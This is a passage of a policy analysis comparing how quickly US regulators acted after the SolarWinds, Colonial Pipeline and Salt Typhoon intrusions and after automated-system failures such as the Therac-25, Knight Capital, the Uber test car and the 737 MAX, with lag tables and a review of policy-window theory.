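Biden's order of 12 May 2021, published in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), was much broader. It came five days after a cyberattack closed the Colonial Pipeline, but its section on suppliers fits the SolarWinds attack better. For example, it called for software makers to keep the systems that assemble their programs separate from the rest of their network. The SolarWinds attackers had inserted their code while the software was being assembled.

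Because the order could bind only officials, Biden had to reach suppliers through the agencies that bought from them. The order set out four steps:

1. Within 180 days, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, would publish preliminary guidelines.
2. Within another 90 days, NIST would issue guidance on specific practices.
3. Within 30 days of that guidance, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, would take steps to make agencies apply it to the software they bought.
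4. Within a year of the order, officials would recommend contract language, so that procurement regulations could bind suppliers directly.

NIST issued its guidance on schedule in February 2022. It had already published the first version of its Secure Software Development Framework in April 2020, drawing on existing methods such as Microsoft's. The framework covers preparing staff and tools, protecting code from tampering, producing software with few flaws, and dealing with flaws found later.

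OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), a memo issued on 14 September, required agencies to use only software whose producers attested that they followed the NIST practices. It came 490 days after the order, although the first three deadlines added up to only 300 days. A producer that could not attest to a practice had to explain how it was managing the risk and draw up a plan to close the gap. The agency could then decide whether to use the software anyway. Agencies could demand an outside assessment of critical products, but otherwise the producer's own attestation was enough.

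OMB first told agencies to collect attestations for critical software by June 2023 and for other software by September 2023. Suppliers needed a standard form, which the government had to clear under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a law that limits how much information officials can demand. The form still wasn't ready in June 2023, and OMB's *M-23-16 Update to M-22-18 Enhancing Software Security* moved the deadlines to three and six months after the form's approval. The update also exempted some free software, according to Crowell & Moring's *Softening the Blow*.

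CISA was supposed to produce the form within 120 days of the 2022 memo, but it took 14 months longer. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024) gives the release date as 11 March 2024. Agencies had to start collecting attestations on 8 June for critical software and 8 September for the rest, according to the law firm Wiley's *What Does CISA’s Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors?*

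By June 2024, three and a half years had passed since the intrusion became public. The president had acted quickly, but each later step depended on a different office finishing its part.

### How the requirement ended

On 16 January 2025, four days before he left office, Biden signed another order to strengthen the requirement. Insecure software was still a problem for providers and users, according to the order (Federal Register, 2025). Suppliers would have had to send CISA machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence, and CISA would have checked them. This would have fixed an obvious weakness, since until then suppliers had mostly assessed their own compliance.

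President Trump removed those additions on 6 June 2025, before any supplier had to comply. Carahsoft's *Executive Order 14028 Improving the Nation’s Cybersecurity* describes them as redundant and says the core of the 2021 order remained in place. The original attestation requirement stayed in effect for another seven months.

OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) withdrew the duty on 23 January 2026. The duty had applied to critical software for 594 days and to other software for 502 days, in both cases less than half the time it had taken to come into force.

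Parts of the old policy remain. Agencies must keep an inventory of their software and hardware and write their own security policies. They may still use the form, or require a supplier to provide a list of a program's components on request, but there is no longer a common minimum across agencies. An agency that wanted software from a supplier with neither an attestation nor an acceptable plan used to need an extension or a waiver from OMB, but it can now rely on its own risk assessment.

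### Paperwork and security

OMB called the old requirement "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also said it had distracted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own risks and had not addressed insecure hardware.

The requirement had applied for less than 20 months, and nobody seems to have measured whether it made software safer. A company could sign the form in good faith and still miss a skilled intruder. The rule also didn't require an outside inspection, though even the weak steamboat law of 1838 had required someone other than the owner to look at the boiler.

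But the form did have some force, because someone with authority to bind the company had to sign it and a deliberate lie could be a crime. That gave security staff an argument to use with managers who wanted to skip a step. The effect of dropping the form also depends on what replaces it. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* notes that the form was meant to standardise how the government checked its suppliers, and OMB had encouraged companies to write one attestation that all their federal customers could use. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) expects each agency to develop its own requirements instead. A supplier to ten agencies could then have to answer ten sets of questions, or none if the agencies don't set any requirements.

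The complaint about hardware is a poor reason to drop the software requirement, since adding a hardware requirement would address it. OMB's better argument is that engineers have limited time and the forms take up some of it. That burden was probably small for large companies that already followed something like the NIST framework, and larger for small suppliers.

### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline shut it down after criminals locked the company's computers and demanded a ransom. The pipeline carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and drivers soon queued at petrol stations. The public could see this disruption, unlike the SolarWinds intrusion.

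The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. It had been able to issue binding security directives for almost 20 years, but had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines. On 27 May, 20 days after the shutdown, it issued a directive requiring operators of the most important pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, have a security coordinator available at all times, and compare their practices with the guidelines. The directive was temporary, but TSA renewed it in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and proposed permanent rules in November 2024.

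Congress passed a law covering critical infrastructure more widely, including power, water and communications. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act became law on 15 March 2022, 312 days after the pipeline closed and 457 days after the SolarWinds intrusion became public. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the act to both attacks. Covered companies will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

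They don't have to do so yet, because CISA must first make a rule that defines which companies and incidents the act covers. According to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, so the final rule was due in October 2025.

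CISA missed that deadline. By September 2025 it expected to publish the rule in May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). Then a funding lapse at its parent department delayed meetings with companies, and the target moved to September 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that it was still there on 10 November.

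Many companies and trade groups had asked CISA to cover fewer organisations, reduce the burden and match other federal reporting rules more closely. The last request is reasonable, since a company in the middle of an attack shouldn't have to describe it differently to several regulators. But the act's own deadlines allowed for most of the delay. Even if CISA had met them all, the final rule would have come almost four and a half years after the pipeline closed.

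### Salt Typhoon and the telecoms ruling

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to China had broken into American internet providers. The group, known as Salt Typhoon, entered at least eight US communications companies in a spying campaign that reached dozens of countries. It used known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, so ordinary precautions might have stopped some of the intrusions.

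The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) thought it already had the power to require such precautions. A 1994 law requires a phone company to build its network so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps, and to ensure that any interception "within its switching premises", where it routes calls, has lawful authorisation. On 15 January 2025, 111 days after the Journal's report, the FCC ruled that the law therefore required carriers to protect their networks against all unauthorised interception. It said carriers were unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords and using a second check at login. The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed more detailed rules for a wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators.

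The administration changed five days later. On 20 November 2025, a new majority voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling, which had lasted 309 days, and also dropped the proposed rules.

The majority gave its reasons in the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). It argued that the 1994 law covered only switching premises and communications in transit, not whole networks or stored data. It concluded that the FCC could not enforce its reading of the law without first making rules. The previous commission had not asked for public comment, and its ruling did not tell carriers which weaknesses to fix first. The majority thought cooperation was working better, because carriers had voluntarily agreed to patch equipment faster, tighten access and share more information. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025),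 three telecoms trade associations welcomed the vote and said the rescinded ruling had made it harder to keep networks safe.

Gomez (2025) dissented in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*. She supported cooperation but wrote that it "is not a substitute for obligation". If voluntary measures were enough, she argued, Salt Typhoon would not have succeeded. She pointed out that the security requirements the majority listed as already in force had not dealt with the weaknesses the hackers used.

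The majority had a fairly strong legal case on switching premises, because the statute uses those words. The earlier commission sensibly answered that an intruder can get into a well-protected switch through a poorly protected office computer, but that technical point does not widen what the statute covers. The majority's complaint about public comment is harder to reconcile with its decision to drop the proposed rules, since publishing them would have invited the comments that the ruling lacked. Gomez says she suggested a bipartisan rulemaking and her colleagues declined.

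In July 2026, Congress's auditor, the GAO, concluded in *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rescission was itself a rule, which the FCC should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The FCC had argued that it was only returning to its previous position. The GAO's decision did not reinstate the January 2025 ruling.

Biden's 2021 executive order created the Cyber Safety Review Board and assigned it to review the SolarWinds intrusion first, but the board reported on Log4j first and never published a report on SolarWinds. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

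### The case against SolarWinds

The SEC, the securities regulator, could not set security standards for software, but it could act against a company that misled investors. On 30 October 2023, almost three years after the intrusion became public, it sued SolarWinds and the company's head of security, Timothy Brown. It accused them of overstating the company's security while staff were recording serious weaknesses.

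In July 2024 a judge threw out most of the SEC's claims but let a narrow group of fraud claims continue, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC dropped those on 20 November 2025, the same day as the FCC vote, and cannot bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives only the agency's discretion as the reason.

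Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds* calls the SEC's reversal in seeking dismissal striking. The SEC had earlier indicated it would go to trial, and in July 2025 the two sides told the court they had a settlement. The SEC then appointed a new head of enforcement, who signed the dismissal herself.

Many security officers had opposed the case. Industry leaders feared that it would turn honest internal warnings into evidence against the people who wrote them, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. Staff might then stop writing warnings down, which would make companies less safe. But investors need some protection from a company that praises its security in public while its engineers document that it is poor. The judge had already rejected most of the case, so its dismissal is weaker evidence of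 a change in policy than the end of the attestation requirement.

### How long each instrument lasted

The table gives the lag to each stage and what happened afterwards.

| Start event | Already in place | Stage reached | Lag | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 13 December 2020 | CISA's power over federal agencies | Order to disconnect Orion, December 2020 | Same day | Emergency measure only |
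| SolarWinds, 13 December 2020 | NIST framework from April 2020 | Executive order signed, May 2021 | 150 days | Trump amended it but kept most of it |
| SolarWinds, 13 December 2020 | NIST framework from April 2020 | Attestation memo issued, September 2022 | 640 days | OMB withdrew it in January 2026 |
| SolarWinds, 13 December 2020 | NIST framework from April 2020 | Attestation in force for critical software, June 2024 | 1,273 days | Ended after 594 days |
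| SolarWinds, 13 December 2020 | NIST framework from April 2020 | Attestation in force for other software, September 2024 | 1,365 days | Ended after 502 days |
| SolarWinds, 13 December 2020 | Securities fraud law | SEC lawsuit filed, October 2023 | 1,051 days | SEC dropped it after 752 days |
| Colonial Pipeline, 7 May 2021 | TSA's power over pipelines | Security directive issued, May 2021 | 20 days | TSA renewed it each year to 2024 |
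| Colonial Pipeline, 7 May 2021 | Voluntary reporting | Reporting act signed, March 2022 | 312 days | Still law |
| Colonial Pipeline, 7 May 2021 | Voluntary reporting | Reporting duties in force | More than 5 years 6 months | Final rule pending in November 2026 |
| Salt Typhoon, public 26 September 2024 | 1994 wiretap law | FCC ruling in force, January 2025 | 111 days | FCC rescinded it after 309 days |

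Biden's orders, like executive orders on AI, were easy for a successor to reverse. His final software order and the FCC ruling were especially easy to reverse because both came in January 2025, less than a week before their opponents took over. That left no time to build them into contracts or routine inspections.

The reporting act has been safer from repeal because the new administration needs Congress to remove the duty to make a rule. The administration could delay the rule, and may yet narrow it. So far, this protection has made little practical difference to companies waiting on the rule. The act has been law for more than four years without requiring any company to report anything, while for 594 days the memo, which is no longer in force, required suppliers to attest to their security.

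Regulations that go through public comment are harder to undo than an executive order but easier than a statute. To repeal one, an agency normally has to propose the change, take comments and defend its reasons in court. In July 2023 the SEC adopted such a rule, requiring public companies to disclose serious cyber incidents. The FCC still listed it among carriers' existing duties in November 2025, on the day the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds. Biden's 2021 order was meant to put software attestation into procurement regulations of this kind, but officials had not done so by January 2026, so OMB was able to end the requirement with a memo of about two pages.

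The pipeline directive is an exception because it was quick and fairly durable. TSA could issue it alone, but it lasted only because officials repeatedly chose to renew it. The disruption had been obvious, and the directive applied to a small number of operators that TSA already dealt with.

Statutes can also expire. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but Congress gave it an expiry date and let it lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. In November 2026, infrastructure operators' associations asked Congress to renew it for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

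## How did regulators respond when automated systems caused the harm?

In the 1980s, a radiation machine burned six patients, and in 2018 and 2019, flight control software helped bring down two Boeing airliners. In both cases, the systems caused harm by following their own programming, without being hacked and without a person directing each step. These accidents, two stock market failures, and a death involving a self-driving car are the closest precedents for incidents involving AI agents.

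Each industry already had a regulator, and in most of these cases the first official step came within weeks. Broader rules took years.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Its maker, the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of the machines in the United States and Canada. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks that stopped a dangerous beam. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

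*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three patients died of complications, although one of them already had terminal cancer.

Two of the accidents happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March and 11 April 1986. Each time, the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a change made during that time. The machine then positioned its equipment for electrons but kept the far stronger beam settings for X-rays. The first Tyler patient was due to receive 180 rads, and later simulations suggested he got 16,500 to 25,000. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and displayed a dose below the prescribed amount, so the operator told the machine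 to proceed.

The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to repeat her keystrokes until he could type fast enough to produce the error at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them that typing speed mattered.

Investigators had much less evidence from the earlier accidents. At the first clinic, in Georgia, the feature that printed a record of each treatment was off. After the second overdose, in Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machines anyway and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". A hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim to explain why it had not blamed the machine for a patient's strange burns.

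The FDA learned of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. On 2 May 1986, 21 days after the second accident, it declared the Therac-25 defective under an existing radiation safety law and demanded a repair plan. AECL had already sent clinics a letter telling them to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape its switch open. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the danger.

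Clinics kept using the machine while AECL and the FDA exchanged drafts of the plan. On 17 January 1987, a different software fault gave another Yakima patient an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended 86. An AECL manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this, but nobody had installed them. On 10 February, the FDA asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatment, as Leveson and Turner report. The final plan, in July, added hardware that could stop the beam independently of the software.

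Leveson and Turner call the FDA's response "impressive" given its inexperience with such problems, and they credit the machine's users with driving the repairs. The FDA deserved that praise more for the first three weeks than for the following nine months. Still, it had a hard choice, because the machine was also treating people with cancer.

It was also hard to hold anyone responsible. The one programmer who wrote the software left AECL in 1986, and company witnesses in a lawsuit could not describe that person's training or experience. Several patients' lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court decided who was at fault.

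### Rules for medical devices and their software

During the Therac-25 accidents, manufacturers had to report serious injuries to the FDA but hospitals did not. The GAO later found that the FDA heard of less than 1% of device-related deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

The U.S. Congress' *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990* closed that gap in law. It gave hospitals ten working days to report a death that a device had probably helped cause. It also let the FDA order a company to stop distributing a dangerous device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. In 1987, the agency had made a request rather than issuing an order. The reporting duty took effect within a year, but the FDA (1995) took five years to issue the detailed regulation. Congress passed the act partly because of the Therac-25, but it was also alarmed by heart valves that had broken inside patients.

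The act also let the FDA regulate how companies design devices as well as how they manufacture them. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* (1996) used that power to require design controls, including checks that software meets its users' needs. The agency cited a study that attributed about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls from 1983 to 1989 to design errors. Another study attributed over 90% of software failures to design. The rule took effect in June 1997, but inspectors did not enforce the design controls until June 1998, twelve years after the Tyler accidents.

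The FDA attributed 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software faults. In 192 of those cases, the company had introduced the fault by changing a product already on sale. A patch can therefore introduce a hazard, which partly vindicates the FDA for insisting that AECL provide a test plan.

IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), an international standard for developing medical software, appeared 20 years after the Tyler accidents. The FDA accepts it as evidence of good practice but does not require companies to use it. The FDA (2024) has kept the 1996 duties but rewritten them to match international rules.

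### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010).

It was hard to identify who was to blame for the 2010 crash. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), blamed a nervous market that was already short of buyers. An investment firm then used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion, and traders quickly spread the shock to other markets, but selling a lot of futures is legal. Five years later, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating prices that day. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders that he meant to cancel, but economists disagree about how much he contributed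 to the crash.

Regulators could act without deciding who was to blame. American exchanges write many of their own rules, and the SEC approves them. On 10 June, 35 days after the 6 May crash, the SEC (2010) approved a five-minute pause in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. Exchanges could start using the pauses the next day. Older circuit breakers covered the whole market, but none had triggered on the day of the crash because the overall fall was too small.

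The first version of the trading pause was a six-month trial for the largest companies. In September 2010, the SEC (2010) extended it to about 1,000 stocks and some funds. In May 2012, it approved a better design, which blocks trades outside a price band, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). Starting with a trial was sensible because a needless five-minute pause does little damage, and the SEC could correct the details later.

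### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost control of its trading program. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had left an unused function in the program and broken it in 2005 by moving some code. A faulty update in July 2012 activated the function. The program no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

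Knight could have caught the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

Responsibility was clear this time because the SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have controls that would stop erroneous orders. The rule had been in effect since 2011, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule. The penalty was under 3% of what the failure had already cost the firm, so a larger fine probably would not have made Knight more careful.

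In November 2014 the SEC adopted a broader rule on trading systems, Regulation SCI, which replaced a voluntary programme from 1989. It requires exchanges and other central parts of the market to test their systems, keep backups and report serious failures. Most firms had to comply from November 2015. The Knight incident was one of several that prompted the rule, along with Nasdaq's trouble handling Facebook's first day of trading in May 2012.

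The rule leaves out most brokers, so it would not have covered the program that ruined Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber, with a safety operator behind the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

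Uber halted its road tests the day after the fatal crash. On 26 March, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test, and by May Uber had closed its Arizona programme, according to METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash* (2018).

The car's data showed that its sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, according to Fortune's (2018) report on the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking to avoid erratic stops. The system did not alert the operator.

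The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) named as the probable cause the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. The board also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's lack of oversight. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

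Blaming the safety driver was fair but incomplete, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber knew about this risk, and it had removed the second person who used to ride in its test cars.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked federal regulators to review test cars before they used public roads, as METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reported. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, did not adopt a mandatory review.

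On 29 June 2021 NHTSA used its existing authority to order companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order also covered driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, and crashes involving these systems probably influenced the order more than Herzberg's death did. In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

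The order did have some force. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California's motor vehicle department acted much faster, suspending Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash.

The House passed a bill on automated driving in September 2017, six months before Herzberg died, but the Senate did not. By the end of 2025, Congress had still not passed a general statute on the subject, and no federal standard tested how well an automated system drives. NHTSA could order a recall if it found a defect, while states decided whether driverless cars could operate.

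### Why one crash did not ground the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

Both aircraft had a program called MCAS, which Boeing had added because the new model's larger engines changed how the plane handled. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

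Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond to the kind of failure that occurred on that flight. But it let other planes of that model keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The FAA had some reasons to think that was enough. The Lion Air plane had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew switched off the motor that MCAS controlled and landed safely. The airline had also fitted a badly calibrated sensor and had a poor safety record. It was easy to conclude that good maintenance and better-prepared pilots would prevent another crash, much as people had once blamed steamboat explosions on careless engineers.

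Within weeks of the Lion Air crash, the FAA's own staff estimated that without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Officials judged that the new instructions made the risk tolerable until the software was ready. This depended on pilots diagnosing an unfamiliar fault within seconds. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but at high speed they could not move the controls enough by hand, and they turned it back on. The public learned of the estimate only in December 2019, too late for outsiders to challenge it.

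After a second crash, coincidence and bad airlines were much less convincing explanations. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union did so the day after. The FAA followed on 13 March, citing satellite tracking and wreckage evidence that linked the two flights. It allowed passenger flights again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors and limited how often it could activate.

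Congress passed an aircraft certification law on 21 December 2020, and President Trump signed it on 27 December. The FAA had long let Boeing employees do much of its safety checking. The act kept this arrangement but gave the FAA more control over those employees, made it illegal to pressure them, and required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS.

The act required new aircraft to have a modern cockpit alerting system after two years. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by that deadline, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

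In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

### Authority, halts and records

The lags for the Therac-25 are measured from the second Tyler overdose, because AECL reported that accident to the FDA and warned every clinic within days.

| Start event | Already in place | Stage reached | Lag |
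|---|---|---|---|
| Second Tyler overdose, 11 April 1986 | FDA's power over radiation products | Machine declared defective, May 1986 | 21 days |
| Second Tyler overdose, 11 April 1986 | FDA's power over radiation products | Request to stop routine use, February 1987 | 305 days |
| Second Tyler overdose, 11 April 1986 | Reporting duty on makers only | Device act signed, November 1990 | 4 years 7 months |
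| Second Tyler overdose, 11 April 1986 | Manufacturing rules from 1978 | Design controls enforced, June 1998 | About 12 years |
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | SEC's power over exchange rules | Trading pauses approved, June 2010 | 35 days |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Market access rule | Penalty, October 2013 | 441 days |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Voluntary programme for exchanges | Systems rule adopted, November 2014 | 840 days |
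| Uber death, 18 March 2018 | State permission to test | Arizona's suspension, March 2018 | 8 days |
| Uber death, 18 March 2018 | NHTSA's power to demand information | Crash reporting order, June 2021 | 1,199 days |
| Uber death, 18 March 2018 | Bill passed by the House | General federal statute | None by the end of 2025, so more than 7 years 9 months |
| Lion Air crash, 29 October 2018 | FAA's power over aircraft | Order on flight manuals, November 2018 | 9 days |
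| Lion Air crash, 29 October 2018 | FAA's power over aircraft | US grounding, March 2019 | 135 days |
| Lion Air crash, 29 October 2018 | FAA's power over aircraft | Certification act signed, December 2020 | 790 days |
| Ethiopian Airlines crash, 10 March 2019 | FAA's power over aircraft | US grounding, March 2019 | 3 days |

Regulators could respond quickly when they already had the authority to act, but they did not always do so. NHTSA had the authority to demand crash reports in 2018 but waited more than three years to use it. At the time, its leaders preferred voluntary guidance for self-driving cars, as the TSA had for pipelines.

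The power to halt operations mattered most while engineers were still working on a repair. Boeing took 20 months to return the MAX to service, longer than AECL took to submit its final plan for the Therac-25 to the FDA. But no passengers flew on a MAX in the United States for most of that time, whereas clinics kept treating patients with the Therac-25, and one more patient received an overdose. A halt also costs the maker money every day, which gives it a good reason to finish the repair properly. Halting Uber's tests was easier because nobody depended on the cars.

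Recorded data mainly helped investigators establish the cause. Sixty-seven days after the crash, the NTSB published what Uber's car had detected. SEC and CFTC staff had a preliminary account of the flash crash in 12 days but needed until 30 September for the full one, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), partly because no single record covered all the markets. In 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build such a record, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. At their March 1987 meeting, Therac-25 users asked for a printed log of what the machine had done. AECL replied that the computer did not have enough memory.

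Regulators did not always act when they had good data. Divers recovered the Lion Air flight recorder three days after the crash, and a report in November 2018 described the repeated automatic nose-down commands, but regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying. They grounded it after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, before anyone had read that plane's recorders.

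## What predicts a fast response?

The FAA acted nine days after the Lion Air crash and NHTSA 1,199 days after Elaine Herzberg's death, although both agencies already had the powers they used. Political scientists have studied differences like this since the 1980s, mostly by asking how an event gets onto the political agenda. There is less evidence on what happens after that, before a binding rule is adopted.

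### Problems, proposals and politics

The idea of the policy window comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Over four years, Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy, asking which subjects officials took seriously and why. He concluded that policy depends on three "streams" that mostly run separately.

In the problem stream, officials learn of a problem through statistics, complaints about existing programmes, or a focusing event. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals for years, often with no crisis in mind, and the workable and affordable ones tend to survive. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A window opens when someone can join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who try to do this policy entrepreneurs.

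This explains why a law can fit its disaster badly. Kefauver's drug bill was mainly about prices, but it was available when thalidomide made the news. Kingdon also thought that a disaster rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It usually has to reinforce a worry officials already have or be followed by other disasters.

The theory is much easier to apply once the outcome is known. A historian can nearly always find an earlier proposal and a favourable mood behind a law that passed, and the theory implies that one of the streams was missing whenever no law passed. A forecaster can check before an incident whether a draft exists, but political will may not be visible until the vote.

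### What makes an event focal

Thomas Birkland tested part of this question in *After Disaster* (1997) by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on his work list five influences on how much political attention a disaster gets: media coverage, deaths and damage, its scope, how many groups speak up, and what those groups think of current policy.

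The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. At congressional hearings about a particular disaster, witnesses in both fields mostly discussed relief. At other hearings, earthquake witnesses mostly discussed a federal programme to reduce future damage, while hurricane witnesses still discussed relief. Earthquake scientists and engineers formed an organised group with ideas about prevention, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes.

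After the Morris worm, computer scientists wanted a response team and got one in 12 days, but nobody had a detailed proposal for imposing security duties on software makers.

Birkland's focusing events are sudden, but Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use a wider category that includes investigative books and slow epidemics such as the birth defects from thalidomide. They call it "commonplace" for scholars to say that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event reveals the dangers of an unregulated market, the public is outraged, and politicians respond. The narrative is an alternative to capture theory, which holds that industries shape regulation to suit themselves.

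According to FDA's *Part II*, the agency had sought powers over false medical claims, factory inspections and advertising since the early 1930s, years before the 1938 drug act. To make its case, it assembled a collection of products that the 1906 law could not stop, including Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that had blinded some women, and Banbar, a worthless "cure" for diabetes. These products had harmed people, and women's organisations campaigned hard for a new law, but trade groups opposed the bill and it stalled.

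According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, most of the arguments were over by 1937, although Congress still wasn't acting. The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths therefore came when little was left to settle. The same deaths in 1933 would probably have led to a much longer fight.

In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, Banner (1997) looked at three centuries of English and American markets and found that crashes led to bursts of new rules, while new technology hardly mattered. In the 18th century, Parliament considered new rules on securities only after sustained falls in prices, and the first significant American law followed a crash in New York in 1792. Neither the telegraph nor the telephone led to a similar burst.

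Banner calls this a general trend with exceptions. He lists six periods of falling prices in 18th-century England, and Parliament considered new regulation during or soon after five of them. It apparently did nothing about the other, which lasted from 1758 to 1762.

He argues that the pattern occurs because a crash removes much of the opposition to regulation. Many people have always distrusted speculators, but while prices rise, many others oppose restrictions because they are making money. On this view, lawmakers may learn little new from a disaster and still be able to pass rules they couldn't pass before.

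Banner's examples also include the 1929 crash, which he says Congress soon followed with federal securities laws. President Roosevelt signed the first of them on 27 May 1933, three years and seven months after the crash but only 84 days after he took office. The change of government seems to explain the date better than the crash does.

### Panic and neglect

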